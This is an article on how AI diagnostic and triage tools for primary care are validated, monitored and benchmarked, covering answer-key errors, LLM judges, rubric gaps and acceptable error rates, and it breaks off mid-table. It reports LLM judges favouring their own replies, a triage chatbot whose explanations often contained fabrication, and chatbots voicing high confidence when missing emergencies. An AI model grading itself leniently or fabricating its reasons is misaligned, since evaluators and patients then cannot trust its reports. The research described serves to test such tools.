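Developers of AI tools that use general practice records to predict a diagnosis seldom test them on outside data in a primary care setting. In *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, Hunik, Chaabouni and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of such tools published up to August 2023. They found 15, only two of which included this kind of test. In one, developers used data from 80,387 emergency department patients to build a model that predicts urine culture results, then validated it on only 472 family medicine patients. The other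 study tested a model for asthma and chronic lung disease on 116 cases.

The reviewers rated none of the 15 studies at low risk of bias. Nine were at high risk, and the other six left out too much information to judge. Ten did not explain clearly how they handled missing data, a serious omission because primary care records contain so many blanks. Two used a predictor that helps define the disease. One of them predicted diabetes partly from fasting glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work for patients who haven't yet had that test.

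Only four studies checked calibration, meaning whether, for example, about 10% of the patients a model gives a 10% risk have the disease. This matters because researchers often build models on artificial mixtures of patients. One British dementia study in the review used 46,560 people with dementia and the same number without. If a model trained on such an even mixture gives a patient a 90% chance of dementia, but only 2% of the practice's patients have it, her actual chance is about 16%, unless the developers corrected for the difference. A GP who believed the 90% figure could frighten a patient who most likely doesn't have dementia.

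Hunik and colleagues conclude that the available models are not ready for clinical use. Their search is now three years old, and the cancer algorithms that Hippisley-Cox and Coupland tested across the UK show that better work exists. But those algorithms overestimated risk outside England, which their developers discovered only by testing them there.

### Differences between groups of patients

A tool can perform well overall but fail more often for some groups. At the 3% referral threshold, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland's algorithm without blood tests was about 30% more likely to miss a woman with cancer than a man with cancer. This may be partly because men and women get different cancers, but that explanation doesn't reduce the harm to the women whose cancers the algorithm misses.

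In the retinal trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. This is only partly reassuring, because the trial could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points in a small group. About 28% of the patients were Black, so perhaps 55 of the 198 with disease were Black.

Differences may also appear in who gets a result at all. The trial could not analyse 73 patients, either because the software couldn't read their photographs or because they lacked a reference result:

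| | Results analysed (819) | Results not analysed (73) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 31% | 48% |
| Black | 28% | 47% |
| Cloudy lens, or lens not gradable | 10% | 48% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference only for the lens, but a simple comparison suggests that the gap between Black patients and everyone else is also unlikely to be due to chance. Cataracts and age may explain some of that gap. Either way, a clinic with many older patients should expect more unreadable photographs than the trial's 4%, and should arrange eye appointments for patients whose photographs can't be read.

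### Monitoring in practice

Before patients depend on a tool, a practice can run it silently and compare its output with what clinicians decided. For a triage chatbot, the most useful cases to compare are those where the tool would have advised less urgent care than the patient received. Silent running also reveals simple faults, such as a field that arrives empty because the local record system stores it under another name. It can't show how patients would answer the chatbot's questions, so a short period of supervised use should follow.

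Once the tool is in use, someone has to check for drift, a gradual change in the patients or in the tool's performance. Some checks need no reference standard. The retinal software flagged 29% of patients with readable photographs in the trial, so a clinic where it flags 10% may have healthier patients or a dirty camera lens. A rising share of unreadable photographs might mean that a trained operator has left. These checks are quick and inexpensive, but the clinic still has to investigate to find the cause.

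Counting missed disease is harder, because patients with a negative result usually don't see a specialist. In the trial, 25 of the 581 negative results (4.3%) were wrong. A maker could measure this error rate in ordinary use by sending expert readers a random sample of the photographs with negative results. At the trial's rate, 200 photographs would include about nine from people with missed disease. The same method works for Penda's green ticks or a chatbot's advice to stay at home, but the samples would have to be larger because dangerous mistakes there are much rarer.

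Each new model version needs retesting. The Penda trial, for example, used GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. A maker can keep a private set of test cases and also run the old and new versions on the same recent patients. If the two disagree about urgency in 3% of 5,000 cases, clinicians have 150 to review, which is perhaps a few days' work. The comparison would catch most new mistakes but not those that both versions make.

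Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the results. A practice and its supplier could agree on stopping rules before launch, when neither has a reason to explain away bad results. They might agree to switch the chatbot off for chest pain after a single confirmed case in which it told someone with typical cardiac pain to stay at home. They might also agree to return every patient to the telephone queue if the tool's advice to stay at home was wrong more often than a set limit. The rules should name the person who can stop the tool without asking the supplier.

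Regulators have not settled most of these details. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on which measures to track and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It is also unclear who is responsible for monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be". She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience this doesn't always happen. Large academic hospitals can check tools themselves, but a practice with four GPs and no data analyst has to trust the vendor.

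### Unrecorded harm and difficult withdrawals

This view depends on harm being detected, and in primary care it often isn't. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with chest pain to rest, and she has a heart attack two days later in another town. The hospital treats her without knowing about the chatbot, and her GP receives a discharge letter that doesn't mention it. She may blame herself for waiting. Nobody files an incident report, and the maker's records show no sign that anything went wrong. When a disease develops slowly, a missed diagnosis is even harder to trace to the tool, because a cancer it missed may not be found until the following year.

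A low number of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. The NHS could link conversations to hospital and death records, but the company behind a general chatbot usually can't do this and doesn't know what happened to the person afterwards.

Withdrawing a tool may also be harder than it sounds. A practice that adopts a triage tool may stop training receptionists to recognise emergencies or reduce the number of people answering the telephone. Its GPs may lose some skill, though the evidence on this is mixed. If the tool then proves unsafe, switching it off causes delays that could also harm patients, so the practice may keep using it despite a known fault. A retinal clinic would face a similar choice, because many of its patients never had regular eye examinations before the clinic began using the software. The maker may also resist withdrawal because it would lose customers, as may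 any politicians who promised the service.

The present rules make this worse because they are strictest for the tools that are easiest to test. A company has to show the FDA evidence for a retinal scanner, but it doesn't have to submit anything before offering millions of people a chatbot that answers questions about any disease. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Limited use under monitoring is a reasonable policy for a tool with a narrow task and a maker that is accountable for its mistakes. The policy offers little protection from a general chatbot, because the chatbot's use isn't limited and nobody has to monitor what happens to the patients.

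Health services can plan ahead so that they are still able to withdraw the tool. Keeping the old telephone system at some practices during the rollout would give patients elsewhere a system to return to. A practice could also switch the tool off for one day a month to maintain its staff's skills and check whether they can still manage without it.

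## Whether test formats, answer keys and graders can be trusted

Everyone who calls for testing AI diagnostic tools before use assumes that the tests measure how well a tool makes clinical decisions. A triage test should show whether a tool would send the right patients to hospital, but the tool's score also depends on the question format, the answer key and the grader. A fault in any of these can let a dangerous tool pass or make a safe one fail. Monitoring a tool in use doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to decide which of its answers were wrong.

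### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later, and *Nature Medicine* published their results in February. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that in the study the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases.

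Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, started with 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine. They wrote two versions of each case, one with only symptoms and history and one that also had findings such as blood results and vital signs. They then varied each of the 60 vignettes in 16 ways, changing the patient's race or gender, adding an obstacle to care, or having a friend or relative play down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. They prompted ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, ask no questions and choose one of four options: A (stay at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to an emergency department now).

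Only four vignettes had D as the single right answer. They came from two cases, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each vignette had 16 variations, giving 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health under-triaged by choosing C in 33 of the 64, which is the 52% figure. These were 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 DKA responses.

During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling these with the original 64 emergency responses, of which 33 (52%) were misses, would lower the miss rate to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. A reviewer pointed out that the variations hardly changed the tool's answers, so 960 responses contain much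 less information than 960 different cases would.

The over-triage was less serious than the figure suggests. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the tool sent nobody to an emergency department unnecessarily. Its usual mistake was recommending a doctor's appointment to someone who only needed to rest at home. Over-triage of non-urgent cases also fell from 95% to 34% when the vignette included test results.

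OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because people don't typically use ChatGPT this way. The journal's reviewers had made a similar objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a forced choice makes scoring reproducible and that tidy vignettes are the best case for the tool, so "performance with incomplete consumer inputs is unlikely to be superior". Their point about the vignettes is reasonable, but it doesn't address the requirement to answer with a letter or the ban on questions, either of which could make the tool look worse than it is.

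ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 such vignettes. In one case, it appeared in all 16 variations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. This finding is harder to attribute to the scoring than others, because anyone can see whether the banner appeared without an answer key or a grader.

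### Letters, free text and conversation

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health itself was not available in their region. They used four formats, all with the same clinical facts:

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
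|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format changed the overall score by less than six points but tripled the under-triage rate on the four emergencies. In free text, the models did not tell these patients to stay at home. For the symptom-only version of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), they typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two LLM judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, and they often scored this advice as C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

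One problem is that the scale has no option for "today". The right advice for the woman with chest pain is hospital assessment the same day, which falls between C and D, so a tool's score would depend on which of the two the judge chose.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that a rate which varies this much with the format mainly reflects how it was measured. This is a convincing criticism of the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. Each format produced a new response, so the researchers can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in its scoring. The advice may also have differed in an important way, because a frightened patient who is told to test for ketones can misread the strip, while one who is told to "go now" doesn't need a test.

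The test format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, all six models chose D every time for the asthma case with test results, but ChatGPT Health chose C for the same vignette and in 13 of its 16 variations. The format and answer key were the same, so the difference must come from the product or the model behind it.

Forcing models to choose from set answers can also make them less accurate. In an earlier experiment with 17 cases of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models did 6.4 points better with natural messages than with the exam format. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation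 "rescues" triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found that multiple choice raised the accuracy of two small models and lowered that of a third. Shuffling the option letters restored the third model's accuracy, which suggests that it was partly responding to the letters themselves. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues report that a structured prompt lowered one model's accuracy by 20.5% and raised another's by 15.4%. Because these effects differ between models, testers can't correct a multiple-choice score with a standard adjustment and have to run each tool with and without answer options.

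A letter answer can also hide bad reasoning. ChatGPT Health was the most accurate tool that Marimuthu and colleagues tested, at 84.6%, but 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. Asking for a confidence rating doesn't help much either. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, the tool's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots expressed high confidence all 23 times they missed an emergency.

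### Labels for diseases instead of patients

A fair format is no use if the answer key is wrong. The first versions of the triage test MedSafe-Dx relied on DDXPlus, the dataset behind it, which assigns one severity to each disease. Clinicians who read the models' answers noticed that many of the supposed failures looked reasonable. Cortico Health Technologies then compared its labels for 150 cases with a new reference based on medical literature. The reference left eight cases undecided. On the other 142, the old labels disagreed with it 37 times (26%), for these reasons:

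| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The dataset gives a disease one severity, however ill the patient is | 25 |
| The dataset's diagnosis program suggested a danger that the symptoms didn't support | 5 |
| The conversion from data to text garbled a symptom | 3 |
| The dataset allows only 49 diseases | 2 |
| The case was truly ambiguous | 2 |

One patient had anaemia and black stools and was taking a blood thinner, a combination that suggests internal bleeding. The old answer key listed the case as benign because uncomplicated anaemia usually is, so a model that correctly raised the alarm would have been marked wrong.

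The old key made mistakes in both directions. Of the 156 answers it marked as missing a danger, only 89 (57%) were unsafe according to the reference. It also passed or failed to score 140 of the 325 answers (43%) that were unsafe according to the reference. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked first and second on an early leaderboard, but on the new one they rank ninth and nineteenth out of 20, and Llama misses 17% of serious cases. The test now includes many newer models and Cortico has changed the scoring, so the labels don't account for the whole drop. Still, a clinic that relied on the old leaderboard could have chosen a dangerous tool.

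The new key uses rules based on each patient's symptoms, and every rule cites a source. In a blind check on 250 fresh cases, the rules agreed with the reviewers on 196 of the 203 cases that had a definite answer. The reviewers were AI models, which limits the independence of the check. AI reviewers also wrote most of the reference for the original audit, while Cortico's authors settled 28 disagreements and verified the citations. The benchmark ranks some of these same reviewers. If they share a blind spot with the models under test, the key will count the shared mistake as correct. Clinicians are now checking the reference.

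Cortico also improved the key by removing cases. An earlier blind check failed several of its criteria, mostly because of one group of patients, so Cortico set that group aside and drew new cases. Leaving out doubtful labels is sensible, but the excluded cases are harder. In the audit, 27.0% of the models' answers on excluded cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on kept cases.

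### Doctors who disagree with the key

Three physicians on the ChatGPT Health study wrote its answer key by independently choosing the urgency of each case. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. However, all three worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, so their agreement doesn't show that other doctors would choose the same answers.

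A physician on Fraile Navarro's team reviewed 15 contested answers and chose a level of urgency within the answer key's acceptable range for only six. The team had selected these cases because they were difficult, so this is not a general rate of agreement, and a single reviewer is weak evidence. But the dispute includes the asthma case, which produced 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. The physician did not think that someone who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler necessarily had to go to an emergency department immediately.

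Ramaswamy and colleagues consider the asthma failures unambiguous. Their argument is strong for the version with test results, in which the patient's carbon dioxide level is slightly raised. ChatGPT Health's response described this as an early sign of poor ventilation, then gave reasons to dismiss it. The symptom-only version omits the result but keeps the label D, much as DDXPlus kept a disease's severity the same whatever the patient reported. An answer key should reflect what a careful doctor could conclude from the message, even if the case writer knows more.

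When two answers are defensible, an answer key can accept both. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used such a key for questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases. It matched the preferred urgency in 77.3% of its responses, and in 88.7% when acceptable alternatives also counted. A buyer comparing two tools needs to know which rule each test used, because the choice changed this score by 11 points.

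### Models that grade other models

Free-text answers need a grader, and for thousands of answers that usually means an LLM judge. Afrasyab tested how much the choice of judge matters by having four models grade the same 200 replies from his missing-information test. The table shows how often each judge decided that a reply was over-committed:

| Replies written by | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
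|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

Any two judges agreed on about 88% of replies. The judges approved 78% of replies on average, and two judges approving that share at random would agree 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). Their agreement therefore exceeded chance by 22 percentage points out of a possible 34, a kappa of about 0.65. This is moderate agreement, too low for a tester to treat the judges as interchangeable.

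GPT-5.5 over-committed in 14% of its replies by its own grading, but in 30% according to the average of the other three judges. It ranked second of the four models when it graded itself, but fell behind Grok when the others graded it. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model's replies more leniently than the other judges did. After Afrasyab adjusted for this, GPT-5.5 still favoured itself by about 10 points, though with only 50 conversations this could be chance. Across all four models, there was a small preference for their own replies. Because the test included only one model per company, it can't show whether a judge favours its maker's models or favours replies in a familiar style. Testers can easily avoid both problems by having at least one other judge grade a model's answers.

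Replacing the judge with a panel of models doesn't guarantee the right answer, however. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. They approved 52% and 70%, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84% of the same replies. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges approved. The real rates of over-commitment may therefore be higher than the judges' figures.

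The clinicians also often disagreed with one another. They gave the same verdict on 74% of replies, and their kappa of 0.47 was lower than the judges' kappa with one another. OpenAI found that its HealthBench grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed among themselves. That is less reassuring if physicians often disagree, because a grader can then meet this standard and still be wrong fairly often.

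### Errors that the criteria don't cover

HealthBench's judge scores each reply against a rubric, the list of criteria for that conversation, so it may not penalize a dangerous mistake that the list doesn't cover. In the invented HealthBench example, Reply A scored 80% for sending the woman with chest pain to hospital. If it had also told her to take ten times the right dose of aspirin, it would still have scored 80%, because none of the five criteria mentions a dose.

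In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took OpenAI o3's answers to benchmark questions and had another model insert one error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, wrong diagnoses, invented evidence and under-triage. A judge then scored the original and altered answers with the benchmark's own rubric.

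On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the most common result was a tie, meaning the error didn't change the score. The researchers reported the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting a tie as half. A rubric that caught every error would get 1, and one that caught none would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably because it has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has more than 11.

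HealthBench's rubrics scored the original answer above the altered one in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types, and did no better than chance for six. The rubrics often covered under-triage and wrong treatments, which their writers could anticipate. Wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, were among the errors they detected least often. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked a sample of the altered answers, and whenever they rated a wrong dose or threshold, they judged that it would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

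A better judge wouldn't solve this. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench grading with two other models, ties were still the most common result. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped the judge catch 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but the judge also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The team then used a program to search for evidence for each claim in 380 tied pairs. The program caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those claims may have been wrong.

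The experiment shows that a high HealthBench score is weak evidence that a tool gets doses right. It doesn't show how often models make these errors, because the researchers inserted them. NOHARM should catch more wrong doses because its answer key includes some doses, but its judge also checks only for listed actions. A simple safeguard for any benchmark would be to plant a few wrong doses among the answers and report how many the grader catches.

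### Scoring the same decisions on paper and in live care

These disputes are hard to settle because each study changes the format, the cases or the grader and then compares the result with another test. None compares a written test with the advice the same tool gives real patients about the same problems. A feasible study would have a triage chatbot talk to 1,000 patients at a few practices while clinicians supervise every chat, as they did in the AMIE study in Boston. Researchers would record its advice, then turn each patient's story into a written case and give it to the same version of the tool twice, once requiring it to choose a lettered option and once letting it answer in its own words.

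If the tool under-triaged 10% of urgent patients when choosing a lettered answer, 6% in free text and 3% in conversation, the written tests would be too pessimistic. The 4-point gap between the first two formats would show the effect of requiring a letter, and the 3-point gap between the last two would show the effect of preventing follow-up questions. It is just as possible that the written tests are too optimistic, because real patients leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step: researchers write the patient's answers in advance so that the model can ask questions before it gives advice. In their free-text test, 37% of responses asked the patient a question, but the test ended before anyone could reply.

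Several doctors who hadn't seen the tool's advice would independently judge how urgently each patient needed care, and the researchers would publish how many doctors chose each level of urgency, not just the majority's choice. If two doctors choose the same urgency for 80% of patients, a tool that agrees with each of them 80% of the time is about as consistent with them as they are with each other. When the doctors disagree, hospital records from the following weeks could sometimes show who was right. If the doctors all agree that a patient needs to go to hospital and the tool advises waiting, the discrepancy is unlikely to be due to a mistake in the answer key.

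## How low the rate of serious error must be, and how many cases can show it

Suppose a sound triage test, with answers that its doctors all agree on, shows that a chatbot wrongly tells 1 in 100 people with an emergency to stay at home. People can accept that figure and still disagree about whether the chatbot is safe enough. Some would compare it with a tool that makes no mistakes, others with the care these patients would otherwise get. They may also disagree about how many needless referrals are worth making to catch one more emergency. Very low error rates are also hard to demonstrate, because a tool with a true serious error rate of 1 in 50 can still complete a hundred cases without a serious error.

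### What to compare the tool with

*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* describes interviews with Swedish women, who found radiologists' mistakes understandable but mostly expected AI to work without errors. Two of them gave a good reason to hold AI to a stricter standard. A radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, whereas an AI system can repeat the same mistake on patient after patient. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with pancreatic cancer, for example, would affect every practice that used the model.

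The physician Joshua Liu thinks AI need not be perfect, since people make mistakes too, but should be at least as safe and effective as the average clinician before anyone uses it at scale. Comparing error rates alone can miss differences in how much harm the errors cause. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of patients with a blood cancer, an AI system made errors on 12.2% of questions, and experts disagreed with one another on 13.6%. The two rates were similar, but the system's errors had more serious consequences on average than the experts' disagreements.

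The average clinician may also be unavailable to the patient. Wu and colleagues ask "compared with what?" and point out that where specialists are scarce, leaving care unchanged also does harm. The Penda trial took this approach by comparing clinical officers who had the assistant with clinical officers who didn't, rather than with doctors, whom few of these patients would have seen.

Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) argue in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people if it keeps to a reasonable standard and relieves a department that is short of staff. They surveyed 44 staff of a Danish radiology department, who on average accepted an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI in diagnosing knee arthritis. In an earlier test, the department's own algorithm had an error rate of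 13%, and human readers had 10–14%. Knee arthritis is seldom urgent, so these percentages don't show what error rate would be acceptable for chest pain.

The most lenient comparison for an AI tool is with no care at all. Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, puts diagnostic error in primary care at 10–15% and adds that people die because of delays. Rowe argues that if possible mistakes rule out AI, they should rule out the existing system too. According to Rowe, one in seven people in the UK now ask a chatbot instead of seeing a GP, a quarter of them because of NHS waiting times.

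The choice of comparison can decide the verdict. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, surveyed Swedish doctors and members of the public, and told them that a triage nurse correctly refers 84 of 100 emergencies among patients with chest pain. Suppose an AI tool misses 10 of every 100:

| Compared with | Emergencies missed, out of 100 | A tool that misses 10 |
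|---|---|---|
| A perfect tool | 0 | Fails |
| Dutch GPs assessing chest pain | 8–19 | Could pass or fail |
| The triage nurse in the Swedish survey | 16 | Passes |
| No care | 100 | Passes |

Users of a public chatbot differ widely in what other care they can get. Suppose 100 users are having an emergency, and without the chatbot 25 would get no care and 75 would see a GP who misses 15% of emergencies. About 36 emergencies would then go unrecognised (25 plus 11). If all 100 instead rely on a chatbot that misses 20%, the total falls to 20, but missed emergencies among the 75 who could have seen a GP rise from 11 to 15. It is fairer to compare each group with the care it would otherwise have had, and to steer people who can see a GP towards one.

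### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Rasmus Arvidsson, a GP, points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that if the only limit is on missed cases, a tool can meet it by declaring every patient ill, which makes the tool useless.

Net benefit is a standard way to put missed cases and false alarms on one scale. It starts from a threshold, the lowest risk at which someone would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At exactly 20%, he is undecided. Of five men at that risk, one has cancer and four would have a needless biopsy, so he must consider one missed cancer as bad as four needless biopsies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* similarly explains that a threshold of 5% implies a missed case is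 19 times as bad as a needless treatment.

For a threshold risk *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the formula is:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × odds at the threshold

Consider 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are in danger. Tool A finds 19 of the 20 and needlessly refers 200 others. Tool B finds only 16 but needlessly refers 50. If one missed case is as bad as 7 needless referrals, the odds are 1/7, and the scores are:

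- Tool A: 0.019 − 0.200 ÷ 7 = −0.010
- Tool B: 0.016 − 0.050 ÷ 7 = 0.009

Referring nobody scores 0, so Tool A is worse than having no tool and sending no one to hospital. Tool B is as useful as a tool that finds 9 of the 20 patients with no false alarms at all. The result changes as missed cases count for more:

| One missed case is as bad as | Threshold risk | Tool A | Tool B | Refer everyone |
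|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 needless referrals | 12.5% | −0.010 | 0.009 | −0.120 |
| 32 needless referrals | 3% | 0.013 | 0.014 | −0.010 |
| 50 needless referrals | 2% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| 99 needless referrals | 1% | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The tools tie at 50 to 1 because A finds three more patients than B but raises 150 more false alarms, or 50 for each extra patient. Above that ratio, A is better. The 3% row uses the English threshold for cancer referral, at which the tools are almost equal. For possible heart attacks, many GPs would probably think 7 to 1 is far too low, since it implies that someone with a 10% risk should stay at home.

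Researchers have applied this method to referrals from general practice. *Prediction of liver disease in patients* compares a risk model with referring everyone and referring no one, to find the thresholds at which the model does better than both. A practice could add a row for its triage nurse or GPs to show whether the tool improves on its current care.

The formula doesn't determine the ratio. A needless referral is worse where the hospital is three hours away, or where the emergency department is already full and the referral makes other patients wait longer. Net benefit also gives every missed case the same weight, so a practice would need separate calculations for conditions as different as heart attacks and slow-growing skin cancers.

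### Where the 7 to 1 ratio comes from

The MedSafe-Dx test penalizes a model 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for a needless escalation. Cortico Health Technologies derived this ratio by dividing the rates considered acceptable in triage literature, about 35% for over-triage and 5% for under-triage. The company calls the ratio provisional and acknowledges that it doesn't measure the harm caused by either mistake.

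Similar figures appear in US guidance on which injured people need a major trauma centre. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients* gives limits of 5% for under-triage and 25–35% for over-triage. The American College of Surgeons accepted 30–50% over-triage until it revised its advice in 2014, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria*, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* still gives a figure of up to 50%. The ratio of the over-triage limit to the under-triage limit could therefore be anything from 5 to 10.

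That range is wide enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher than the less cautious Kimi K3 at 7 to 1, but it would score slightly lower at 5 to 1. Cortico hasn't published scores at other ratios for its latest test, though anyone can calculate them from the error rates.

Cortico's 7 also differs from the 7 in the example of Tools A and B because it compares percentages of the serious and benign groups, which count equally in the score. If 20 of 1,000 patients are in danger, one missed case is 5% of the serious group, while one false alarm is about 0.1% of the other 980. Under Cortico's method, one missed patient would therefore count as much as 343 needless referrals, and this weighting would strongly favor Tool A. Anyone who quotes "7 to 1" needs to say whether it compares numbers of patients or percentages of each group.

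### Limits that clinicians and the public have proposed

There is no agreed limit for medical AI, and developers largely set their own targets, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. The FDA agreed minimum figures for the retinal screening tool IDx-DR, but those apply to one disease and one product. For chest pain, several groups have suggested numbers:

| Who | Most missed cases they would accept | Most false alarms they would accept |
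|---|---|---|
| Swedish physicians, for AI triage | 5 of 100 emergencies | 50 of 100 patients who need no referral |
| Swedish public, for AI triage | 0 of 100 emergencies | 50 of 100 patients who need no referral |
| Most Dutch GPs, for patients without typical symptoms | 0.1–1.0% | 50 for each acute coronary case |
| Most emergency physicians | Under 1% | Not given |
| Kline and colleagues | 2% | Not given |

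The Swedish rows come from Arvidsson and colleagues' survey, which had response rates of 45% among doctors and 31% among the public. Both groups wanted AI to do better than the nurse, who missed 16 of 100 emergencies and needlessly referred 66 of 100 patients. No finite test could prove that a tool meets the public's understandable demand for no missed cases.

The other rows come from *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (2018), in which Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues surveyed 313 Dutch GPs and summarised earlier proposals. They think GPs can't meet both of their own limits by judgement alone. To miss fewer than 1%, GPs would have to refer almost everyone, and if they kept needless referrals to 25–50 per case, they would miss 1–5%. Four in five of the GPs would welcome a decision aid, so a good AI tool would have willing users. Kline's 2% is the only limit in the table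 with an explicit derivation. It is the risk at which further testing does at least as much harm as good, which corresponds to about 49 needless tests for each missed case.

These percentages are hard to compare because the Swedish figures are shares of emergencies, while the Dutch survey asked about the risk for each patient with chest pain. If 50 of 1,000 such patients have acute coronary syndrome, missing 1% of all patients means 10 missed cases, or one in five. A tool with the 95% sensitivity that the Swedish doctors want would miss two or three. A developer could therefore advertise a "1% miss rate" for a tool less sensitive than the Swedish nurse.

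A tool's overall accuracy does not show whether its rate of serious error is within the limit. The Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a comparison of two FDA-cleared cancer-screening algorithms, in which the one with better performance figures was less safe under the strictest safety requirement.

A sensible limit also depends on the task and on the safeguards that might catch a mistake. *Paper to Pixels* summarises a proposal by Cabitza and colleagues to set a minimum accuracy according to how critical the task is, how well people perform it and what margin of error clinical practice accepts. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, which concerns a tool that screens colon biopsies, says that a higher error rate may be acceptable if other safeguards stop mistakes from reaching the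 patient.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* uses a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI must be to keep final errors under 10%. The AI had to be right 80.6% of the time when experienced nurses did simple tasks, and 89.4% when novices did complex ones. The simulation relies on data from outside nursing, so the exact figures mean little, but a tool for inexperienced users plausibly needs to be more accurate. A tool for patients alone at home would presumably need to be more accurate still.

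### What a test without errors can rule out

Suppose a practice settles on a limit and a tool then passes 100 test cases without a severe error. Its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which works out at about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

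| Cases without a severe error | Upper limit on the true rate | Errors this could mean at 1,000 visits a day |
|---|---|---|
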